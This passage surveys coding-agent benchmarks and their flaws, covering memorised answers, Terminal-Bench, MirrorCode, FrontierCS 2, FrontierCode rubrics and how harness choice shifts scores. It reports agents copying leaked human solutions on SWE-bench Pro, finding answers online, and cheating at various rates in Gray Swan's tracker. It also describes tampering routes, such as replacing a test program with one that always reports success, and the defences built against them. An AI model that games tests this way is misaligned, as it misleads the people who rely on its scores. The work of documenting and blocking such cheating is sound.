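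The researchers then disguised the repositories. They renamed files, classes and functions, so a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code within files and rewrote code near the fault without changing what the program did. An agent that depends on remembering the original should do worse on the disguised version.

All four models did worse, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8% and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The models kept between about three quarters and nine tenths of their original scores. New names lowered scores much more than reworded issues, which made no difference to two of the three models tested with them.

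To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, the team also tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them, or about 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Some of what the models lost was familiarity with the project rather than knowledge of the answer. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, but arrived at the same patch. The original names had helped it find the relevant code. Experienced Django developers benefit from the same familiarity at work, but it becomes a problem when people use the score to predict how an agent will handle an unfamiliar private codebase.

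Part of each remaining score may still come from memory, since a model might recognise the logic of a fix even under new names. The four models also ranked well below the top models of 2026. The experiment would have to be repeated on a model that scores 97% to find out how much of that score it would keep.

*BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks that it classes as contaminated and recalculates the scores. The ten leading entries on Verified lost up to 11.8% of their scores, which would take a score of 75% down to about 66%. On tasks rated at one to four hours of work, all ten lost more than 20%, which suggests that memory helps most on the hardest tasks, though few tasks in Verified are that long. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, scores fell by up to 55.9%, so some results there may be mostly recall.

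In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its own results for memorisation. A judge model estimated how likely it was that each patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If a problem looked suspicious for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. It concluded that memorisation did not explain the new model's improvement. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and a check based on similar text could miss a model that remembers one required name, such as edit_only, and writes the rest itself.

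This evidence supports the claim that models recall some Verified answers, but not that their scores mostly reflect recall. Familiarity added roughly 6 to 14 points for the models that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested, which is more than enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

### Obtaining an answer instead of working it out

Some agents find an answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the evaluation's designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation. Unlike memorization of answers from training, it depends on how testers set up the evaluation, so they can address it without retraining the model.

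Copying leaked answers could change a score substantially on the original SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed leading model had copied the human solution on 351 tasks that counted as solved. When they blocked the copying, 237 of those tasks still counted as solved. The other 114 are worth 15.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. Copying an answer therefore does not prove that a model could not have solved the task, but in about a third of these cases it apparently could not. They also describe another team's repair, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

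The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 for this reason. The change lifted OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Benchmark operators now try to prevent copying and void runs in which they detect it.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable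 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Gray Swan's rates do not measure how much of a model's coding score comes from cheating, because Gray Swan writes its own private scenarios and counts some misconduct that would not affect a coding benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most, still solved 94.9% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro, where the testers had blocked access to outside answers. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues identified as the hardest, it solved 58.8%, compared with 90.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

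## Coding tasks written specially for the test

Many of the faults in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro arise because their builders had to make fair questions out of code changes that were not written for a benchmark. Tasks can instead be written for evaluation from the start, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE. Task writers can then choose how hard a task is, state everything the tests will check, and pose a problem whose answer is not yet on the web.

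Writing tasks specially for a test has drawbacks. The sets are small, as with DeepSWE, because every task needs an author, a working solution and reviewers. The tasks also reflect what their authors found interesting and hard, whereas harvested tasks roughly reflect what programmers had to do. Written tasks tend to be neater than ordinary work too, since an automatic test needs a fixed definition of success.

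### What a Terminal-Bench task contains

Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched Terminal-Bench in May 2025. It tests agents on work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. This work goes far beyond repairing a repository. Early tasks included building the core of the Linux operating system from source code, configuring networks and analysing scientific data.

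Each task in the first release of Terminal-Bench had a written instruction, a container, a reference solution and a set of tests. The container is an isolated computer environment with the files and programs the task needs, so every agent starts from the same state. The reference solution is usually a script of commands that a person has checked. If it passes the tests, the task is solvable and the tests accept at least one correct answer.

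One early task supplied measurements from a Raman spectrometer, which identifies materials by the light they scatter. The agent had to fit curves to two known peaks and write each peak's position, width, height and offset to a file. The data were in nanometres, but scientists usually give these peaks' positions in wavenumbers. The agent looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumber positions and got nonsensical results, including negative heights. It said it was checking the results but didn't notice the problem. Tests for a task like this need to check only the numbers in the file, so an agent may use any program or method.

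As in SWE-bench, every test must pass, so an agent that fitted only one of the two peaks would get nothing.

Outside contributors write many of the tasks, and the review has become stricter. For version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a language model and human reviewers screened each submission, and experts in the field checked that the tests matched the instruction. Then one agent ran the reference solution, one made an honest attempt at the task, and one tried to pass by cheating.

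### From version 1.0 to version 4.1

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, checked more carefully |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks from seven fields |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 repaired, longer time limits |
| 4.1 | Autumn 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, revised tests |

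Some of the first tasks depended on things outside the container. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives the example of a task to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.0 was meant to fix such problems, and people and language models extensively checked every task.

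Even so, Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. That is 31%, about the same as OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, so writing tasks specially for a test does not by itself prevent faults, though the faults here were of a different kind. *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to the benchmark, attributes nine to changes in outside software or websites and eight to limits on time, memory or processing power that were too tight for valid solutions. In the remaining 11, the instruction and the tests did not match. One instruction specified a query for the database system PostgreSQL, but the tests required the dialect of another system, Spark.

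The faults had made agents look worse than they were, and repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points. But Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

By mid-2026 the leading models all had similar scores near the top of version 2.1, and the Terminal-Bench team replaced it with version 3.0, which had harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. For version 4.0, released a month later, the team removed two tasks that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to attempt, two whose solutions had become public and two with unresolved technical problems. It also gave agents eight hours for each task, after finding that time limits had caused some failures.

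The removal of tasks with public solutions shows that a new task's advantage can be temporary. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks, and agents may use the internet while they work. The team asks them not to search for solutions and says this works surprisingly well. After people found cases of cheating on version 2.0, the team also began to require a full record of every successful attempt and to give a zero to any agent that had found the answer online.

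Frequent revisions also make Terminal-Bench scores hard to compare over time, so a score means little without its version number. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0.

### Grading in a separate container

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has guarded against tampering much as DeepSWE does. The grading software copies the agent's finished files to a second container and runs the tests there, so an agent gains nothing by, for example, replacing a program that the tests call with one that always reports success.

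The finished files can include source code, a database snapshot, a mathematical proof, a musical score or a design for a machine part. The operators keep these files, so they can regrade old work when they find a bad test. The first part of the version number now changes when new tasks or limits require testers to run the agents again, and the second part changes when they need only regrade the saved files. Version 4.1 required only regrading, and Snorkel AI reports that its revised tests are harder to pass by cheating.

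### The latest Terminal-Bench scores

Artificial Analysis ran version 4.0 itself, and its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. One task is worth 1.5 points, so about two tasks separate first place from third. Snorkel AI's list for the same version ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 64.8% and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 60.9%. The six-point difference between Kimi's two scores may come from the harness, the settings or chance. A later section examines these possible causes.

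Snorkel AI lists a system called Copilot Fusion at 71.2% on version 4.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 65.8%. Scores have risen quickly, though none is near the maximum. The best score on version 3.0 at its launch in July was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.0 is somewhat more lenient, but Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports only 37.3% for the same model on that version.

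### MirrorCode: rebuilding a whole program

An earlier benchmark, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025), used end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a user would and so do not depend on its function names. It took more than 1,400 jobs, worth $1 million in total, from the freelance site Upwork and reported how much of the money a model would have earned. The prices roughly measured each task's value, though a client may pay a lot for a job that is tedious rather than difficult.

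MirrorCode applies end-to-end testing to entire programs. According to Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, Epoch AI built the test with METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks. METR also funded the work. The agent has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. It has no internet access. If the documentation does not explain how the program handles an empty file, the agent can run the original program on one to find out.

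The new program must then produce exactly the same output as the original, including error messages, on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of these from the agent, so a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests would fail. Grading takes place on a separate system without the original program, so the agent can't pass by submitting code that secretly calls it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

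This design deals with the missing requirements that spoiled many SWE-bench Pro tasks, because the agent can look up any required behaviour by running the original program. It also gives the agent a more complete specification than most programmers get. Companies sometimes rewrite an old system in a new language, but most new software has no finished version to copy.

The 25 programs range from small command-line tools to large ones, in fields such as cryptography, data compression and bioinformatics. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes one of them, gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure because only a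 perfect result counts as solved, but Epoch AI regards the rebuilt program as nearly perfect.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest programs would take a person months to rebuild. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Attempts for the public ranking are now limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The ranking covers only the 15 larger programs, each rebuilt in two programming languages.

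Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% in June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model failed the most complex tasks. Both results predate the models that now lead Terminal-Bench, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Memorization is a greater concern here than in Terminal-Bench because most of the original programs are open source, and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may still have raised the scores. Three of the 25 programs are private.

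### FrontierCS 2: beating the researchers' own code

Tasks in Terminal-Bench and MirrorCode require an agent to do something that a person has already done, while those in *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) require it to do better. For 47 of the 48 tasks, the team took the software released with a published paper, deleted the code that implements the paper's main idea and gave the agent the rest. The agent has to write a replacement that outperforms the original. These 47 tasks draw on 44 papers, and the remaining task is a code-breaking challenge written for the benchmark.

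The agent has five hours and can submit versions as it works. A judge program on a separate system runs each version on a set of development cases and sends the agent a score. The agent then chooses one version as final, and the judge runs it on cases the agent has not seen. The agent passes only if this version beats the researchers' code on every metric in every case.

Beating the code means meeting a threshold for each metric. For example, SVG-EAR is a method that speeds up video generation by calculating some parts exactly and estimating the rest. The agent's version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the original and keep three measures of image quality within narrow margins of the original's. A model that had memorized the deleted code perfectly would still fail if it reproduced that code, because its version would be no faster. This strongly protects the test against leaked answers,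 even though the papers and their code are public.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, an attempt that misses one requirement fails even if it improves on the original in other ways. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every video and, on average, closer to the exact calculation, but it failed on image quality in two clips. The rule also gives large and small improvements the same credit. In a task about looking up a database entry without revealing which one, Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a list of values in each reply with two checksums and cut the data sent far more than any other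 successful agent. Mang and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code, because neither the pass nor the numerical score distinguished it from the other successful solutions.

A pass is good evidence that an agent can improve on expert code when the goal is precise, but weaker evidence that it could have had the original idea. The 28 teams of researchers had to find a problem and show that their idea worked. Claude Opus 5.5 started with a working system, a gap where the important code belonged and a score to improve, so it would be too strong to say that it outdid them.

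### The designs compared

The table includes SWE-bench Verified for contrast. Where the time column gives an agent's time limit, that figure is not an estimate of how long a person would need.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Number | Human time or agent limit | Grader | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Past pull requests | 500 | An hour or less for 455 tasks | Hidden tests from the project | Public |
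| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Written by contributors | 66 | Agent limit of 8 hours | Tests in a separate container | Public |
| MirrorCode | Existing programs to rebuild | 25 programs | 2–17 weeks for gotree, months for the largest | Exact match with the original's output | 22 public, 3 private |
| FrontierCS 2 | Research code with the key part deleted | 48 | Agent limit of 5 hours | Measurements against the researchers' code | 48 public, over 100 more private |

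All four graders check what a program does when it runs. An agent could pass MirrorCode with thousands of lines of code that no programmer would want to maintain. FrontierCode tries to address this problem by assessing whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

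## Grading whether code is good enough to merge

A project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes every hidden test because it fixes only the tested case, breaks something elsewhere or makes the code harder to work on. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR concluded that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

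### Maintainers review the patches

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning package), one on Sphinx, and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the AI patches. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old fix or recognise an AI's style.

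The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and applied their usual standards, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. That made the review more lenient than a real one.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had once merged every one. METR took this as the realistic maximum and divided the agents' results by it:

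adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

A raw merge rate of 34% therefore becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than their raw ones. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%. So the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

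There is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so chance could move it by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one person made every decision.

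The maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code or failure to solve the problem. The last reason is the most serious for the benchmark, because it means the tests were too loose. OpenAI's audit of Verified was unlikely to find loose tests, since it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but METR found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

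Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still about half of their test scores, so fussiness over small details does not explain the gap. METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers, though Verified has too few long tasks for a stable estimate.

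Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, and the newest model it tested is now more than a year old. The study is a good reason not to read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues", but it doesn't show how today's agents would do with the same reviewers.

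### FrontierCode's tasks and scoring rule

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, maintainers write down their standards once, and programs and a judge model can then apply them to any number of patches. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 developers built the benchmark's 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

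The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Each gives the project's general guidelines for tests, formatting and style, and a short description of the task. The agent has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. Programs and a judge model grade the result on six axes, using criteria that the maintainers wrote.

| Axis | What the patch must do | Main check |
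|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Solve the problem | Hidden tests, which a model may adapt |
| Regression safety | Leave existing features working | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Build properly and meet formatting rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Include tests that detect the original fault | The agent's tests, run on the unfixed code |
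| Scope | Change only what is necessary | Limits on files, size and location |
| Code quality | Follow the project's conventions and be readable | A judge model with a written criterion |

Each task has its own list of criteria, and its author marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the patch, such as a wrong result or an unacceptable loss of speed. Non-blockers cover matters such as readability that a maintainer might let through. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it does not, then

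score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ, otherwise

Suppose the criteria are worth ten points in total. A patch that meets every blocker but misses non-blockers worth two points scores 0.8, while a patch that misses a single blocker scores 0 even if it meets every other criterion.

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. No attempt can score more than 1, so the pass rate is always at least as high as the average score. If the average score is 45%, at most 55% of the patches were unfit to merge.

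At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The 13.4% score got the most attention. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter whose writer had contributed to the project, contrasted it with scores above 50% on tests like SWE-bench and took it as a sign that coding was much less "solved" than those tests implied. But some of that contrast comes from counting only the hardest third of the tasks. If the model used the same settings throughout, the first two figures imply that it scored about 87% on the easiest 50.

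### Three unusual graders

SWE-bench ignores any tests the agent writes, but maintainers usually expect a fix to include a test. FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the original, unfixed code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. This check takes little compute and needs no judge model, but passing it doesn't mean that a test is good. A test that calls a function the agent added will crash on the old code no matter what it checks.

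The scope grader checks for patches that do too much. It can forbid changes to certain files, require the agent to delete others, and cap the number of changed lines. A judge model can also check that the changes stay within a particular function. Reviewers have to read every unnecessary change, and each one might introduce a fault. But if the maintainer sets the cap too low, it could penalise an agent that sensibly tidies up nearby code.

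A third grading method addresses a problem that ruined many tasks in SWE-bench, where tests rejected good patches for using names the tests didn't expect. A tool called mutagent has a language model edit the tests, or sometimes the application's code, to fit the agent's design before the tests run. In the pylint task from Verified, it could have replaced get_annotation in the tests with whatever name the agent had chosen. The tests still decide whether the patch passes, but the model might edit too much and remove the difference a test was meant to catch.

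### Is LOG_WARNING a fair reason to reject a patch?

One published task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program whose warnings were scattered through the code. The agent had to create a single function, LOG_WARNING(), and use it for every warning in the program. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

Some warnings run over several lines. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

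```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so no test of the program's output could tell them apart. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, the first version will write the whole warning there, while the second will write only the first line there and still print the rest on the screen. The single function was meant to make such changes safe, and the agent had been told to "encapsulate all warning logs" in it, so a maintainer would be right to ask for a correction.

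The patch scored zero, but the instructions also describe the function's use in terms of messages that begin with "warning:", which an agent could take to mean only the first line. A contributor could fix the problem in a few minutes after one comment from a reviewer. FrontierCode, like METR's study, gives the agent no such comment. The blocker is therefore a fair test of whether the first draft is ready to merge, but a poor measure of how much useful work the agent did, since a patch that needs three small edits scores the same as one that doesn't work at all.

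### Trying to break the rubrics

Written criteria are harder to check than ordinary tests, because two working patches can deserve different scores. Each FrontierCode task's author first records the reason for every criterion, then tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If the solution passes, the criteria are too loose. Devin also looks for further loopholes.

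The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the criteria are too strict. The author then writes four more solutions of varying quality, meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check whether the rubric can separate mediocre work from good work. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and the researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks themselves.

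This is more thorough than the original checks on SWE-bench and deals directly with both loose and strict tests. However, it can't cover every design an agent might come up with, and most of the people who look for faults also built the benchmark.

Lu and colleagues use the figure of 81% for two different claims about FrontierCode's benefit. In some places, they say its rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Elsewhere, they say it has 81% fewer misclassifications of any kind, which would include good patches that fail, than "other leading benchmarks". It would be a coincidence if both came to 81%.

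The 81% figure is also a relative reduction, so the error rate it implies depends on the starting rate. If SWE-bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in 32% of attempts, as Datacurve reported, an 81% reduction would leave about 6%, while a starting rate of 10% would fall to about 2%. Cognition also made the comparison before Scale AI repaired Pro. It found considerably fewer wrong verdicts on its own benchmark than on the original Pro, at least of the kind where bad patches pass. That does not establish the launch post's other claim, that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking of models. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 hardly changed its ranking, so fewer errors need not mean a different or better order.

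### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

The tasks are private but come from public projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the change that the maintainers eventually merged. Version 1.1 therefore separates ordinary use of the internet from looking up a source that contains the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a run flagged for unfair use gets a zero. Programmers look things up all the time, so this is more realistic than cutting off the internet, but it relies on the operators to spot cheating.

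Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has 132 tasks, including security repairs and work to make software faster, from a wider range of projects. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. There are also 43% more blocking criteria.

Many of the stricter criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt might report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and an agent that fixes only the reported one fails.

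OpenAI treated requirements missing from the prompt as faults in SWE-bench Pro, but here they are deliberate. The difference is whether a careful agent could work them out. An agent could not have learned from pylint's code that a new function had to be called get_annotation, but an agent that has found a bug can search for others like it. Some cases are less clear, such as the SymPy task. OpenAI judged it unfair that the tests covered two faults missing from the issue, but a demanding maintainer might have said the agent should have examined the whole function.

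Claude Opus 5.5 led the October ranking with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1's 100-task set. These results came out two weeks before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so they do not include the company's newest models.

A score of 45.5% is also hard to translate into what maintainers do in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Audits often found subtle faults in the original changes, including a security hole that Cognition reported to the project. Correcting these faults improves the reference solutions, but FrontierCode's standard may then be higher than the one real contributors had to meet, and some merged changes might well fail its blockers.

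### Who can check the results?

Keeping the tasks private makes them much harder to memorise, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. OpenAI and Datacurve could find faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. Latent Space noted questions about variance and reproducibility on the day FrontierCode came out. Cognition has published the LOG_WARNING task and offered to evaluate other companies' models, but outsiders can learn little about the other tasks from one example.

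The rubrics also depend on personal judgment. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted, and one maintainer may block a patch over a flaw that another considers minor. With a fixed rubric, every model is held to the same standards, so the results are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating what share of patches is good enough. But the comparison can still change with the rubric. GPT-5 would have done better against Anthropic's models if METR's reviewers had cared less about style.

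A judge model adds another source of error, which the blocking rule magnifies. If a judge model decides ten blockers on a task, and each verdict is independently right 98% of the time, a perfect patch would get through only about 82% of the time (0.98^10). With fourteen blockers, that would fall to about 75%. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary tests wherever a program can settle the question and keeping the judge model mainly for matters such as readability.

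The most obvious reason for caution is that Cognition sells a coding agent, trains its own models and ranks them on its own benchmark. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted Cognition's new model with a score of 50.0% on the 100-task set of version 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. Cognition also has access to private tasks that its competitors cannot study.

SWE-2's other results do not suggest that it had an unfair advantage on FrontierCode in particular. In the same announcement, it beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 73.0% to 67.4% on DeepSWE, which belongs to another company, but loses by 27.3% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. When FrontierCode 2.0 came out, Cognition published a score of 23.9% for SWE-2, about half that of the leading model, which suggests that the company did not design the new version to favor its own product.

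Outside runs also offer some protection. Artificial Analysis runs all 132 tasks of version 2.0 in its own harness, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge model, so Cognition can't favour its own model by giving it better settings or more attempts. A program scans the record of each attempt, and the attempt gets a zero if the agent looked up the solution. But the tests and rubrics are still Cognition's, so a blocker that most maintainers would consider unreasonable would lower scores in both sets of results. A stronger check would be to repeat METR's experiment on FrontierCode, with maintainers who had no part in writing the rubrics. They would review a mix of passing and failing patches without knowing which were which, and the researchers would count how often they agreed with the grader.

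## How the harness, the computing budget and chance change a score

Artificial Analysis and Snorkel AI report scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 that differ by about six points, but both could be right. Besides the model, a score depends on the harness, how much reasoning the model does, the machine it works on and chance. Any of these can change the score by more than the few points that separate the leading models.

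### What a harness decides

The harness determines what an agent can do, what it remembers and when it has to stop. mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness from the team behind SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python, according to *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026). It gives the model only a command line. It never shortens the session history, so an attempt ends when the history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and automatically condense a long history.

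They also send the model much more text. The instructions and tool descriptions that accompany every step take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026).

Limits on steps, time and money are also part of the setup. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed mini-SWE-agent 120 commands and $5 per turn, while OpenCode, which has no built-in limit on either, could run until it reached its 40-minute limit. An agent that runs out of time can lose credit for work it has already done. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that 22 of 81 runs stopped by the time limit had already produced a patch that passed the tests.

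### One model in several harnesses

On average, current models depend less on the harness than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024, though some pairings of model and harness still affect the score a lot. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, without internet access, and reran many of the setups unchanged to see how much a score varies by chance. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models passed. Where a cell has several numbers, they come from repeated runs of the same setup.

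| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, a gap well within what chance could produce. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did running the same setup again, while changing the model altered 26%.

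In the exceptions, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but trailed both rivals by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the other 445 tasks. Part of that deficit probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt Qwen to continue when a reply hit the length limit. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits that explanation but could still be luck.

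The choice of harness may affect weaker models more than stronger ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of successive requests on the same repository. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 did equally well in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenHands, a larger open-source harness.

The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, found a similar pattern in data from the software company Ramp. GPT-6 Luna's score fell by almost ten points (52.4% to 42.6%) when it moved from its own harness to a generic one, while Claude Fable 5.2's barely changed (73.4% to 73.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 3.4 points. A model's strength can't fully explain these differences, though, because GPT-6.1 Terra also lost almost ten points, while Muse Wonder, which is about as strong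 on Artificial Analysis's general index, lost less than one.

Some wide gaps between harnesses are based on very few attempts. *FrontierHarness Eval*, by Runta, a company that sells the machines agents run on, tested Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations and reported pass rates from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had 30 attempts, so the best passed five more than the worst.

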